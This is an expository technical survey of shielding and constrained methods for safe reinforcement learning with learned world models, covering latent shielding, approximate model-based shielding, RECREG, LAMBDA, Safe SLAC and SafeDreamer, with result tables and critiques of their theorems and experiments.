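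He and colleagues therefore use a shield introduction schedule, which determines when the shield is active. In the image task, the agent trains without the shield for ten episodes, taking random actions in the first five. The shield then acts in every third episode, in every second episode after 20 episodes, and in every episode after 30. In the cliff task, the shield starts after 60 episodes, and the agent acts randomly in the first 50. He and colleagues later listed other possible schedules in their workshop slides, such as waiting until the world model's error stops changing much, but left open which schedule is best.

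An experiment tested the idea by comparing five agents with a schedule and five without one over the first 100 episodes of the image task. The agents with a schedule consistently earned more reward. The published comparison covers only reward, so it does not show how many extra violations the unprotected episodes caused. This gap matters because, in a real car, an inexperienced agent would be driving without a shield during those episodes.

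Goodall and Belardinelli found both the penalty and the schedule tricky to tune.

### Results in the grid world

The image task is a grid world. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and can move up, down, left or right or stay still. It earns 100 points for reaching a black target and loses 40 for entering a red square, 10 for standing still and 1 for any other step. An episode lasts 500 steps. In one version the grid is fixed, and in the other a program generates new grids.

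He and colleagues compared their agent with Dreamer without a shield, Dreamer with a bounded prescience shield that has access to the simulator, and CPO. The figures are averages over five agents trained from different random seeds. Test results are per episode, and training violations are totals:

| Grid | Measure | Latent shield | No shield | Simulator shield | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Test reward | 15,067 | 13,148 | 12,468 | −2,925 |
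| Fixed | Test violations | 0.30 | 2.25 | 0 | 13.43 |
| Fixed | Training violations | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 | 16,455 |
| Generated | Test reward | 8,084 | 6,825 | 1,938 | −1,588 |
| Generated | Test violations | 4.50 | 33.7 | 0 | 19.60 |
| Generated | Training violations | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 | 18,705 |

Latent shielding reduced test violations by 87% in both versions, and the shielded agent earned more reward than any other agent. In the fixed grid, it also had 45% fewer violations during training than the unshielded agent.

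In the generated grids, training violations fell by only 8%. The standard deviation was 1,852 with the shield and 4,686 without it, so the shield may have made no difference. The violation predictor can memorise the dangerous squares in a fixed grid, but in generated grids it has to recognise them in new places, which probably took most of the training to learn. The agent became safer only after 14,000 violations, so the shield did little to make training itself safer.

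The comparison also does not separate the effect of the shield from that of its penalty, because no agent had the penalty without the shield. The penalty changes the policy itself, so some of the improvement in tests may come from a better policy rather than from rejected actions.

The simulator shield had no violations in either grid, in training or in tests. It uses the exact rules, so its results are the standard that the learned model has to approach. Its reward in the generated grids was low but varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 3,552. He and colleagues suggest that an agent that never enters unsafe states has difficulty representing them. They gave the world models of three agents the same picture and the same ten actions, then compared their predictions. The latent-shield agent's predicted pictures were the most accurate. This fits their explanation, but one visual comparison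 is weak evidence for it.

The grid world is quite an easy test of looking ahead in images. The shield's horizon was only two steps. The agent moves one square at a time with no braking distance, and its actions always have the intended effect, so it can usually avoid a red square in the last step before entering it. The agent with the latent shield reached a target about every three steps in the fixed grid, so the distances to targets must also be short.

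The pictures contain 12,288 numbers, but safety depends only on which square the agent is in and which squares are red. A person could write a model of this in minutes, and the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates such models automatically. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a useful safety model from pixels without being told where the squares are, but not that this works where a handcrafted model would be hard to write.

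### Results at the cliff

The cliff task has the opposite strengths. It requires some foresight, and the shield looked six steps ahead, but the agent observes distance and speed directly. An episode has 20 steps on a road 10 units long:

| Chance that controls stick | Measure | Latent shield | No shield | Simulator shield | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Test reward | 8.57 | 10.76 | 10.50 | 7.56 |
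| 10% | Test violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 |
| 10% | Training violations | 58.2 | 90.0 | 24.0 | 973 |
| 50% | Test reward | 8.10 | 6.63 | 7.10 | 6.44 |
| 50% | Test violations | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 50% | Training violations | 91.8 | 157.6 | 80.4 | 3,126 |

In the milder version, latent shielding reduced training violations by about a third. In tests, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent had any violations, but the shielded agent earned 20% less reward. The standard deviations are around 3, so the exact size of this reduction is uncertain, but one would expect the noise and the weighted predictor to make the agent too cautious.

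When the controls stuck half the time, the latent shield had the best averages in tests. He and colleagues suggest that the learned model represents chance better than the simulator shield does. They find the result impressive because the latent shield tried only 20 sequences at each step, while the simulator shield tried 1,024. But the simulator shield was at a disadvantage in this task because it can only handle discrete actions, so the researchers rounded the acceleration to one of four values, including full braking and full acceleration. The difference between 0.18 and 0.22 violations is also tiny compared with the standard deviations of 0.84 and 1.18.

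The training figures are more convincing. With both settings, the latent shield led to fewer violations than no shield, and the difference was much larger than the variation between runs. The simulator shield, which knew the rules exactly, did better still, but it could not prevent every fall when the controls stuck at random.

### CPO's violations

Achiam et al. designed CPO to keep the expected cost close to a limit after every update. He et al. set this limit to 5 in the grid worlds and 0 in the cliff tasks. The trained agents exceeded it in all four tasks, with on average 13.43 and 19.60 violations per episode in the grid worlds and 3.40 and 0.48 in the cliff tasks.

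This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes exact updates and even then allows the agent to exceed the constraint limit by a large amount. CPO had also probably not finished learning in the grid worlds. An agent that wandered for 500 steps without reaching a target or entering a red square would score −500, and CPO scored far below that. The results mostly show that a model-free method could not learn this task from images in the time it had.

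CPO's training totals also cover longer runs, twice as long as the other agents' in the grid worlds and five times as long at the cliff. If its violations were spread evenly over training, CPO would have had about 8,200 in the fixed grid over the same number of steps as the others, several times the 1,262 with latent shielding. In the generated grids it would have had about 9,400, fewer than the latent-shield agent's 14,018. At the cliff, its totals would have been about 195 and 625, well above those of every other agent.

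### A shield without a guarantee

Bounded prescience shielding and latent shielding differ in what people have to supply:

| | Simulator shield | Latent shield |
|---|---|---|
| State description | The simulator's internal state | Learned by the encoder |
| Dynamics | The simulator's program | Learned |
| Safety labels | Hand-written checks for every simulated state | Hand-written checks for visited states, a learned predictor for imagined ones |
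| Backup policy | The first action of any safe sequence, otherwise the agent's own choice | Another action that passes the check, otherwise a random one |

He and colleagues thus achieve their aim of removing the handcrafted dynamics and state description, but they give up the formal guarantee. They acknowledge that the shield enforces safety only in the learned model, and that safety in the real environment depends on that model's accuracy. They leave open whether a verifiable version is possible.

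Even a perfect world model would not give the latent shield the guarantee of a classical shield, because the latent shield looks only a few steps ahead, samples a handful of futures and may end up choosing an action at random. According to Heck and colleagues, if someone can formally guarantee how accurate a learned safety model is, it can be combined with their shield to give provable safety. In 2021, nobody had such a guarantee for a neural network that predicts latents from images.

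In a later talk about the work, He and colleagues list the method's drawbacks. Errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead, so the horizon has to stay short. The shield overestimates violations, which hinders exploration. The method also gives no measure of how approximate it is.

The paper won the best-paper award at a 2022 workshop on AI safety, and it is most useful today as the origin of an idea that later work developed. Its direct successor, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), drops the penalty and the schedule and replaces the random action with a learned backup policy. The same researchers later derived error bounds for learned models. More recent shields that use latent world models, such as *JEPA-Shield* (2026), add calibrated margins around the predicted motion and keep a proposed action only if a valid backup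 remains available.

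## Approximate model-based shielding on Atari games

He et al. gave no bound on how wrong their shield's risk estimates could be. In April 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli proved one for a shield that knows the true dynamics. Later that year, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) turned to learned models, added a bound on model error, and tested the method on five Atari games played from screen images.

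### A learned backup policy and a longer horizon

Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS) uses DreamerV3, a later version of the agent He and colleagues used. The world model is again a recurrent state-space model, and people supply only the safety labels. AMBS differs from latent shielding in three main ways.

The first is a cost predictor, which replaces the yes-or-no violation predictor. A state that breaks the safety rules has a cost of 10, and any other state has a cost of 0. If the model can predict that the cliff car will fall, but not whether it will fall in this step or the next, it can predict a cost of 5 for each step, and the total of 10 still indicates a fall.

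The second is a learned backup policy. It is trained in the world model like the task policy, but it minimises cost and ignores reward. It takes over whenever the shield rejects an action. If engineers already have a good backup policy, such as full braking for a car, they can use that instead.

The third is a pair of safety critics. The shield simulates only 15 steps ahead, because model errors build up, and a critic then estimates the cost of everything that follows if the agent keeps to its task policy. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot on a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. Standing on the belt breaks no rule and a short look-ahead does not reach the vat, but a critic can learn that the belt leads there. The shield uses the lower of the two critics' estimates to avoid needless interventions, whereas latent shielding errs toward intervening too often.

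With the critics, the shield's horizon is 30 steps, or 120 frames, which is two seconds of play and still much shorter than the delay between throw and miss in the bowling game. The shield adds up the discounted costs of an imagined future and counts that future as unsafe if the total reaches about 9.2, the discounted cost of a violation in step 30.

The critic's estimate is an average over possible outcomes, but this test treats it as a definite outcome. If the agent has an 80% chance of falling after the first 15 steps, the critic's estimate is at most 8, and the shield counts that future as safe. Beyond the imagined steps, the shield therefore detects only violations that are almost certain.

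### Bounded safety

Let $\Psi$ be the safety rule for a single state, for example "no collision, and stopped if the light is red". A state $s$ satisfies $\Delta$-bounded safety if

$$\mu_s = \Pr(\text{the states at steps } 0,1,\dots,n \text{ all satisfy } \Psi) \ge 1-\Delta,$$

where the agent starts in $s$ and follows its task policy. Giacobbe and colleagues had introduced the strict version with $\Delta = 0$, which may require checking every possible future. Allowing a small risk makes it possible to estimate $\mu_s$ from a sample.

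The limit applies to one stretch of $n$ steps at a time, so an agent with a 10% risk in every 30 steps has only about a 3% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. The definition also covers only the task policy, so it does not limit the risk after the backup policy takes over.

### Four theorems

The first theorem assumes that the shield can sample futures from the true dynamics. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its estimate of $\mu_s$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true value if the number of futures $m$ satisfies

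$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples can stray from the true mean.

The second theorem covers a learned model. It measures model error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the car's controls stick with a probability of 10% and the model predicts 10.3%, the distance is 0.003. Suppose that this distance is at most $\alpha \le \epsilon/n$ in every state. Then the same accuracy requires

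$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

futures, four times as many, because half of the permitted error $\epsilon$ is now reserved for the model.

The third theorem says how much experience is enough to keep the model error below $\alpha$ in a given state when there are finitely many states $S$ and actions $A$. The agent learns the transition probabilities by counting, and must have tried every action that its policy takes with more than a negligible probability at least

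$$m \ge \frac{|S|^2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times in that state, where $m$ now counts visits.

The fourth theorem deals with hidden states. Let $b$ be the latent, and suppose that it contains everything the agent's history reveals about the true state. Write $\mathcal T$ for the true transition probabilities and $\widehat{\mathcal T}$ for the learned ones. Then

$$D\big(\mathcal T(s'\mid b),\widehat{\mathcal T}(s'\mid b)\big) \le D\big(\mathcal T(b'\mid b),\widehat{\mathcal T}(b'\mid b)\big),$$

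where $D$ can be the total variation distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The model's error about the next true state is at most as large as its error about the next latent. DreamerV3's training reduces the second error, so it also pushes down an upper limit on the first. The supposition about the latent is a strong one, though, and the theorem gives no way to test it.

### What 512 futures can establish

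In the experiments, the allowed risk $\Delta$ is 0.1, the permitted error $\epsilon$ is 0.09, and the shield simulates 512 futures per decision. Since the estimated probability of staying safe may be 0.09 too high, the shield accepts an action only if at least $1 - 0.1 + 0.09 = 99\%$ of the futures are safe, which allows at most 5 unsafe futures out of 512.

This makes the shield much stricter than an allowed risk of 10% suggests:

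| Share of unsafe futures in the model | Chance that the action passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 59% |
| 2% | 6% |
| 3% | 0.2% |

Goodall and Belardinelli chose the cautious version of the shield. In their April 2023 work, they mentioned that one could instead subtract the margin and accept any estimate above 81%. The shield would then rarely block a safe action, but it would let through actions with up to 97 unsafe futures.

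With the true dynamics, the first theorem limits the probability that an estimate is off by more than 0.09 to

$$\delta = 2e^{-2 \cdot 512 \cdot 0.09^2} \approx 0.0005.$$

With a learned model, the second theorem gives

$$\delta = 2e^{-512 \cdot 0.09^2/2} \approx 0.25.$$

The listed setting for this probability is 0.01, which would require about 1,300 futures. A one-sided bound, which covers only the dangerous error of overestimating safety, is still about 0.13. These are upper limits, and a good model may produce far fewer bad estimates, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

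Even the figure of 0.25 depends on the model error staying below $0.09/30 = 0.003$ per step in every state, for a horizon of 30 steps. The printed proof omits a factor of two when it adds up the errors, so the limit should be 0.0015.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the model is off by at most $\alpha$ at each step. Each step then adds at most $\alpha$ to the difference between the predicted and true distributions of states, so after $t$ steps the difference is at most $\alpha t$. This bound grows linearly, not exponentially, which makes the theorem possible.

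The worst case comes close to this limit. If the cliff car has a 0.3% chance per step of sliding over the edge and the model overlooks it, the model predicts no risk where there is a real one:

| Risk per step that the model overlooks | Real risk over 15 steps | Real risk over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 54% | 79% |

An error of 0.3% per step can therefore use up almost the whole margin of 0.09, leaving hardly any for sampling error. Many errors will be harmless, such as a wrong prediction of the scoreboard, so Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the condition may need to hold only in states that matter for safety. But someone would have to identify those states, which is work that learning the model was meant to avoid.

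The third theorem requires a lot of experience even on a small grid of 10 by 10 cells with four actions. Each move can end in at most four cells, and for such cases Goodall and Belardinelli allow $|S|$ to be replaced by 4. With $\alpha = 0.003$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the agent then needs about 14 million trials of each action in each cell, or 5.7 billion steps in total. With $\alpha$ at its corrected limit of 0.0015, it needs four times as many.

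The theorem is very cautious, so the real requirement is lower. Measuring a probability of 10% to within 0.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 trials. Doing this for all 400 combinations of cell and action would still take about 15 million steps, more than the 10 million that each Atari agent had for a whole game.

The agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so it cannot estimate transition probabilities by counting what follows each one. The condition also applies to unvisited states and refers to the true transition probabilities of the latents, which nobody knows. DreamerV3's training loss cannot show whether the condition holds, because it is an average over recorded experience and compares two learned distributions, one that uses the current image and one that does not. DreamerV3 also stops reducing the difference between them once it falls below a set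 value, a technique called free bits.

Finally, the theorems assume that the shield samples all $n$ steps from the model. AMBS samples only 15 and relies on a critic for the rest, and none of the four theorems bounds the critic's error. Goodall and Belardinelli value the theorems because they help operators choose settings such as the number of futures. These settings let an operator control the sampling error but not the model error.

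### Five games, one run each

The safety labels came from Giacobbe and colleagues. In *Assault* the agent must not be hit or overheat its gun, in the racing game *Enduro* it must not crash, and in *Kung-Fu Master* it must not lose energy or a life. In the basketball game *Double Dunk* it must not step out of bounds or shoot before clearing the ball. In *Seaquest* it must avoid hits, keep enough oxygen and surface only with a diver on board. The emulator repeated the previous action instead of the agent's chosen one with a probability of 25%.

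Goodall and Belardinelli compared AMBS with DreamerV3 without a shield and with a version that has a Lagrangian penalty on costs. They also trained IQN and Rainbow, two model-free agents that knew nothing of the safety rules. The table gives total violations in training:

| Game | DreamerV3 | With AMBS | With penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
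| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | Did not converge |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

The best score in any single episode was:

| Game | DreamerV3 | With AMBS | With penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
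| *Assault* | 14,738 | 44,467 | 19,832 | 9,959 | 9,632 |
| *Double Dunk* | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | Did not converge |
| *Enduro* | 2,369 | 2,367 | 2,365 | 2,375 | 2,383 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 97,000 | 117,200 | 97,200 | 51,600 | 59,500 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,860 | 145,550 | 1,940 | 34,150 | 1,900 |

Compared with plain DreamerV3, AMBS cut violations by 97% in *Kung-Fu Master*, 92% in *Double Dunk*, 45% in *Seaquest*, 33% in *Assault* and 21% in *Enduro*. Its score barely dropped in any game and rose substantially in three. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the choice of rules, since an agent that avoids hits and keeps enough oxygen also plays better.

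*Enduro* is the exception, because both model-free agents crashed less often than the shielded one, although they had no safety information. Goodall and Belardinelli do not know why, but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to this game. The shielded agent averaged 0.4 violations per 30 steps over all of training, which is consistent with a 10% risk limit only if the violations came in clusters.

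Each agent trained with only one random seed per game, for 10 million steps instead of the usual 50 million. The large difference in *Kung-Fu Master* is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the smaller reductions might not recur in a second run. The best episode of a single run is an even less reliable measure. The Lagrangian agent used settings chosen for another benchmark, so its poor results are weak evidence against penalties in general.

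The comparison leaves out latent shielding, AMBS without the critics, and AMBS with a random backup policy, so it is unclear which of the three changes helped. The totals also include the early part of training, when the model, the critics and the backup policy were still unreliable. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting from recorded or expert data to shorten this phase.

### Continuous control in 2024

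*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applied the next version of the method to simulated robots instead of games. It replaced the condition on total variation distance with one on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easier to calculate for many continuous systems. The divergence must stay below $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$ in every state. With the same settings as before, this limit is 0.0000045 per step, which keeps the total variation distance below 0.0015, the corrected value of the earlier limit.

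Suppose a robot's next position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the model predicts that standard deviation exactly. To meet the condition, the model's predicted mean position must be within 0.3 millimetres of the true mean. If the motion is deterministic, any error breaks the condition, because the model then gives the actual position zero probability. Other researchers have worked out how much data is enough for some classes of system, including linear ones, but no such result covers a world model trained on images.

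The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a series of goals and should avoid marked hazards. The agent saw 64 by 64 pixel colour images. AMBS on its own gave very unstable returns, which Goodall and Belardinelli think came from a conflict between the shield and the task policy. If the shortest way to a goal leads through a hazard, the task policy steers the robot towards the hazard and the backup policy brakes, but neither steers the robot around it. This conflict rarely arose in the Atari games, because the actions that scored well were mostly safe too.

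They therefore gave the task policy some safety information during training, in one of three ways:

- **Penalty critic.** The algorithm subtracts the expected future cost from the expected future reward. This brings back a penalty, but one for predicted violations and not, as in latent shielding, for every intervention.
- **Probabilistic logic.** The algorithm also scales the reward for an action by how much that action reduces the chance that the backup policy can keep the robot safe. If the chance falls from 90% to 9%, the reward counts for a tenth.
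- **Counterexamples.** The algorithm reduces the weight of rewards from imagined futures that contain a violation. With the listed settings the effect is mild, since a future with one violation still keeps about half its weight and a safe one about 0.7.

The table gives the average return and the total violations in training, over five seeds:

| Task | Lagrangian penalty, no shield | AMBS, penalty critic | AMBS, probabilistic logic | AMBS, counterexamples |
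|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, hazards | 19.2 / 24,996 | 17.3 / 9,354 | 17.8 / 13,937 | 18.2 / 10,766 |
| Simple robot, larger area, hazards and vases | 15.8 / 52,157 | 10.6 / 29,720 | 10.3 / 30,673 | 9.2 / 30,839 |
| Two-wheeled car, hazards | 11.2 / 28,639 | 8.9 / 11,423 | 5.9 / 13,236 | 6.0 / 14,500 |

AMBS reduced violations by between 41% and 63%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, extending up to 40% of the average to either side, but the shielded agents' intervals don't overlap with the unshielded agent's in any task. This is better evidence than the Atari results because it comes from several runs and a stronger comparison. AMBS also lowered the return in every task, by about a third or more in the larger area. When Goodall and Belardinelli extended the first task from one million frames to ten million, the agent with the plain penalty critic became unstable. The returns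 of the other two shielded agents stayed close to that of the unshielded agent.

### Looking ahead with the backup policy

AMBS assumes that the agent will follow its task policy after the proposed action. Early in training, that policy may not have learned to brake, and the shield then rejects actions from which the car could easily recover. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) change this assumption in *RECREG*. Their shield checks what happens if the agent takes the proposed action once and the backup policy acts from then on. Their shield with Gaussian processes uses the same test, but in *RECREG* the agent learns the backup policy.

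RECREG also handles rules about sequences of events, such as "surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver". As in classical shielding, an automaton tracks the relevant past, and the agent plans over pairs of environment state and automaton state. The diver rule needs an automaton with 31 states.

The risk limit now applies to a whole run instead of a moving window. The user chooses a total risk $\epsilon$ and divides it into allowances $\epsilon_0,\epsilon_1,\dots$ that add up to at most $\epsilon$. At step $t$, the shield permits an action only if the risk of ever breaking the rule afterwards is below $\epsilon_t$ under the backup policy. Dividing a 1% limit equally over 100 steps, for example, allows 0.01% per step.

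Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total risk then stays below $\epsilon$, provided that the backup policy alone would meet this limit from every starting state. The proof does not cover one case. Suppose the limit is 10%, with 5% allowed for each of two steps. The first step has an unavoidable risk of 9%, and the second has an optional risk of 4.5%. The backup policy meets the limit because it would decline the optional risk. In the first step, every action exceeds the allowance, so the backup policy acts. In the second, the shield allows the optional risk because it is below 5%, which brings the total to 13.1%. In general, the argument supports a limit of $2\epsilon$. The way they divide the risk in practice avoids this problem, because it subtracts each step's immediate risk from what is left of the limit.

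RECREG has three modes for environments with finitely many states:

| Mode | Knowledge of the dynamics | When the shield's checks are reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | People supply every transition probability | From the first step |
| Model-based | The agent estimates the probabilities by counting | With a stated probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | The agent learns the risk of each action directly | Only as training continues without end |

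The two learning modes also assume that danger shows itself within a known number of steps $H$. A car that has passed its last chance to brake soon crashes, for instance. In the model-based mode, the number of visits to each combination of state and action must grow with

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \ln\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $\epsilon'$ is smaller than the allowance for one step. With $H = 10$ and an allowance of 0.01%, the first factor alone is ten billion. The small allowances that limit the total risk therefore make the guarantee for a learned model even harder to reach than in 2023.

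To discourage the task policy from choosing actions that the shield rejects, RECREG assigns those actions a value of zero. If rewards are never negative, no permitted action can have a lower value. Under further standard conditions, the task policy converges to the best policy that the step-by-step limits allow.

Over ten seeds, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all of the small grid worlds and control tasks, falling short mainly in the larger ones. The learning modes are unlikely to have collected as many visits as the theorem requires, so the method seems to work long before its proof applies. The exact mode earned higher returns than ProbShield in four tasks. ProbShield is an earlier shield that is also given all the probabilities but makes the agent divide its risk among possible next states. In one of the four, a media-streaming task, the exact mode's measured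 safety was 95.1% against a required 96%, a shortfall within the statistical error.

For image observations, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3. DreamerV3's latent state already summarises the past, so this version omits the explicit automaton state. They tested it in *Seaquest* over five seeds, under the diver rule and under a rule on oxygen, hits and surfacing. Under both rules, it earned more reward than AMBS and a Lagrangian agent while keeping violations low. The diver rule is the better test, because the second rule closely matches good play and even DreamerV3 without any safety mechanism rarely violated it. The guarantee for this version again requires a sufficiently accurate world model.

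## Training a safe policy inside a learned world model

The shields of He and colleagues and of Goodall and Belardinelli use a world model to check the agent's actions. The same model can also be used to train the policy itself to respect a cost limit, so that no separate check is needed. If Dreamer's world model predicts cost as well as reward, the policy can learn from imagined sequences to avoid danger, with a Lagrange multiplier setting the penalty for each violation.

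Training a safe policy inside a learned world model requires less human input than any of the shields. The world model learns the state description and the dynamics, and the method needs no backup policy because nothing rejects the policy's actions. People only have to supply the safety labels, which take the form of a cost signal from the environment at every step.

### What an average limit allows

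Most of these methods treat the task as a constrained Markov decision process and limit the average cost. In Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the cost, and the usual limit is 25 per episode.

An agent can meet this limit with 25 violations in every episode, or with 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. The difference hardly matters if a violation means driving through a puddle, but if it means pushing against a person, neither pattern is acceptable and the limit must allow no violations at all.

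As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, note that a cost limit can also bound the probability of reaching a harmful state. Let $C$ be the number of violations in an episode. Every episode with a violation has $C \ge 1$, so

$$\Pr(C \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[C].$$

The bound is informative only if the average is below 1, so a limit of 25 gives no assurance about individual episodes.

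*State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) applies the safety requirement to individual states. Its agent learns a barrier-like function meant to separate the latent states where it can stay safe from the others. The algorithm trains this function and the policy together on sequences generated by the world model.

### How a policy profits from its model's errors

Suppose the cliff car's world model was trained on little data from hard braking at high speed. It predicts that the car can stop from 15 m/s within 15 metres, but the real car needs 22.5. Braking late gets the car to the edge sooner and earns more reward, so the policy learns to start braking 16 metres before the edge. The car stops in time in every imagined run, but the real car goes over the edge at about 8 m/s.

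The algorithm can exploit such errors without searching for them, because it selects plans that score well, and a plan can score well either because it is good or because the model is wrong in its favour. The more plans the algorithm compares, the more likely it is to pick one that scores well because of a model error. Suppose it compares 500 plans that would each cause one violation, and the model's predictions of the number of violations have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest prediction will be about 0.09 violations, so the chosen plan will look almost harmless.

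As and colleagues say such a policy "overfits" to its model. Wang and colleagues add that a policy trained in imagination can keep the model's biases even if it no longer uses the model when it acts. A shield that used the same model would also miss the late braking.

If the agent continues to collect experience, the model learns from the fall how long braking really takes, but only after the accident has happened. An agent that learns only from recorded data avoids the accident in training, but its model never receives the correction. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) describes this kind of training for self-driving cars. DreamerV3 learns from recorded bird's-eye-view images and predicts possible futures with safety estimates.

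### Pessimism about cost

LAMBDA, an agent developed by As and colleagues, addresses the problem by using several world models that all fit its experience reasonably well. Because training them separately would take a lot of computation, LAMBDA instead tracks how the weights of a single recurrent state-space model fluctuate during training, and treats this spread as a measure of uncertainty. At each update it draws five sets of weights, and each resulting model simulates 15 steps under the current policy. A critic estimates the costs that follow, and LAMBDA uses the highest of the five estimates.

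Suppose LAMBDA's five models predict 10, 14, 18, 22 and 31 violations per episode. The average is 19, which is within a limit of 25, but LAMBDA uses the highest prediction, 31, and raises the penalty. Once the agent has gathered enough experience that all five predictions fall between 17 and 20, the same policy meets the limit. This pessimism therefore discourages policies that rely on predictions the models disagree on.

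LAMBDA also uses the highest estimate for rewards, which here is optimistic and encourages exploration. If a model overestimates the reward for braking late, the policy can therefore still learn to do so, and only the cost estimate discourages it.

With only five models, the real cost of a given policy would exceed all five estimates with a probability of one in six, even if the real environment behaved like a sixth draw from the same distribution. In addition, As and colleagues have to assume that the true dynamics are among the models the agent considers plausible. If the training data contain no hard braking, all five models may be wrong about it in the same direction.

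They tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with first-person images of 64 by 64 pixels, a limit of 25 and five random seeds. "Goal" means driving to a series of targets, "Push" means moving a box to a target, and "Button" means pressing the right button among several. Doggo is a walking robot:

| Task | Test reward | Violations per test episode | Violations per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
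| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

After training, LAMBDA stayed below the limit of 25 violations per 1,000 steps in all six tasks, while CPO exceeded it in all of them. During training, however, LAMBDA's average exceeded the limit in five of the tasks. In PointGoal1, it committed 34,000 violations over a million steps. Two model-free agents with Lagrangian penalties had slightly lower violation rates on average, but they trained for five to fifty times as many steps.

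In another test, As and colleagues replaced the highest estimates of reward and cost with averages over the five models. The resulting policies were less safe and earned less reward, and the agent failed to learn PointButton1. This change removed both the optimism about reward and the pessimism about cost, so it is unclear how much the pessimism contributed.

The work by As and colleagues left open how an agent could also satisfy the limit during training. SOOPER, which As co-developed, satisfies the limit during training if its smoothness assumptions hold, but people have to supply a cautious policy at the start.

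### Counting violations in real episodes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão et al., 2022) argues that LAMBDA's pessimism keeps it further below the limit on violations than necessary. In PointGoal1 it had 11 violations per episode when 25 were allowed, and a less cautious policy might have earned more reward. This criticism is fair if violations up to the limit are acceptable, but if every violation does damage, having fewer is an advantage.

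Safe SLAC, an agent developed by Hogewind and colleagues, learns a latent model that predicts observations, rewards and costs. Its policy and safety critic take the latents as input and learn from recorded sequences rather than imagined futures. Errors in the predicted dynamics therefore cannot create false experience, but the critic can still be wrong. Hogewind and colleagues found that when the critic's estimates also set the Lagrange multiplier, they were too biased for the agent to learn safe policies. They instead adjust the multiplier according to the violations counted in real episodes.

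LAMBDA calculates its multiplier from imagined costs. If all its models wrongly predict that late braking is safe, the multiplier falls, whereas counting real accidents would make it rise. If the critic also gives late braking a cost of zero, the penalty is zero however high the multiplier is.

On the same six tasks and with the same limit, Safe SLAC learned policies that stayed within the limit in every task except DoggoGoal1, where the policy slightly exceeded it. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made the walking robot in that task safer but reduced its reward. Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA in PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. In PointGoal2 it needed about 40% more experience to match LAMBDA's reward, then continued to improve. Safe SLAC took 10 hours and 14 minutes to run a million steps in PointGoal1, and LAMBDA took 13 hours and 20 minutes. The comparison is rough because Hogewind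 and colleagues used three seeds and took LAMBDA's scores from the earlier publication, but it suggests that imagined experience is not essential at a limit of 25.

### SafeDreamer and a limit of two

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) lowered the limit to an average of 2 violations per episode. The limit was kept above zero because a learned cost model may predict a small cost even in a perfectly safe state, and a planner with a limit of zero might then reject every plan.

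SafeDreamer adds a cost predictor and a cost critic to DreamerV3. It comes in three versions, two of which plan before each action:

1. The planner draws 500 sequences of 15 actions, and the world model predicts the rewards and costs of each.
2. It scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode and accepts a sequence if

$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t \hat c_t < b,$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $L$ the length of an episode, $\hat c_t$ the predicted cost and $b$ the limit.

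3. If too few sequences pass, the planner selects the ones with the lowest predicted cost. Otherwise it selects those with the highest predicted return among the sequences that passed.
4. It draws new sequences similar to the selected ones and repeats the process, for six rounds in total. The agent then executes the first action of a sequence drawn from the final distribution and plans again at the next step.

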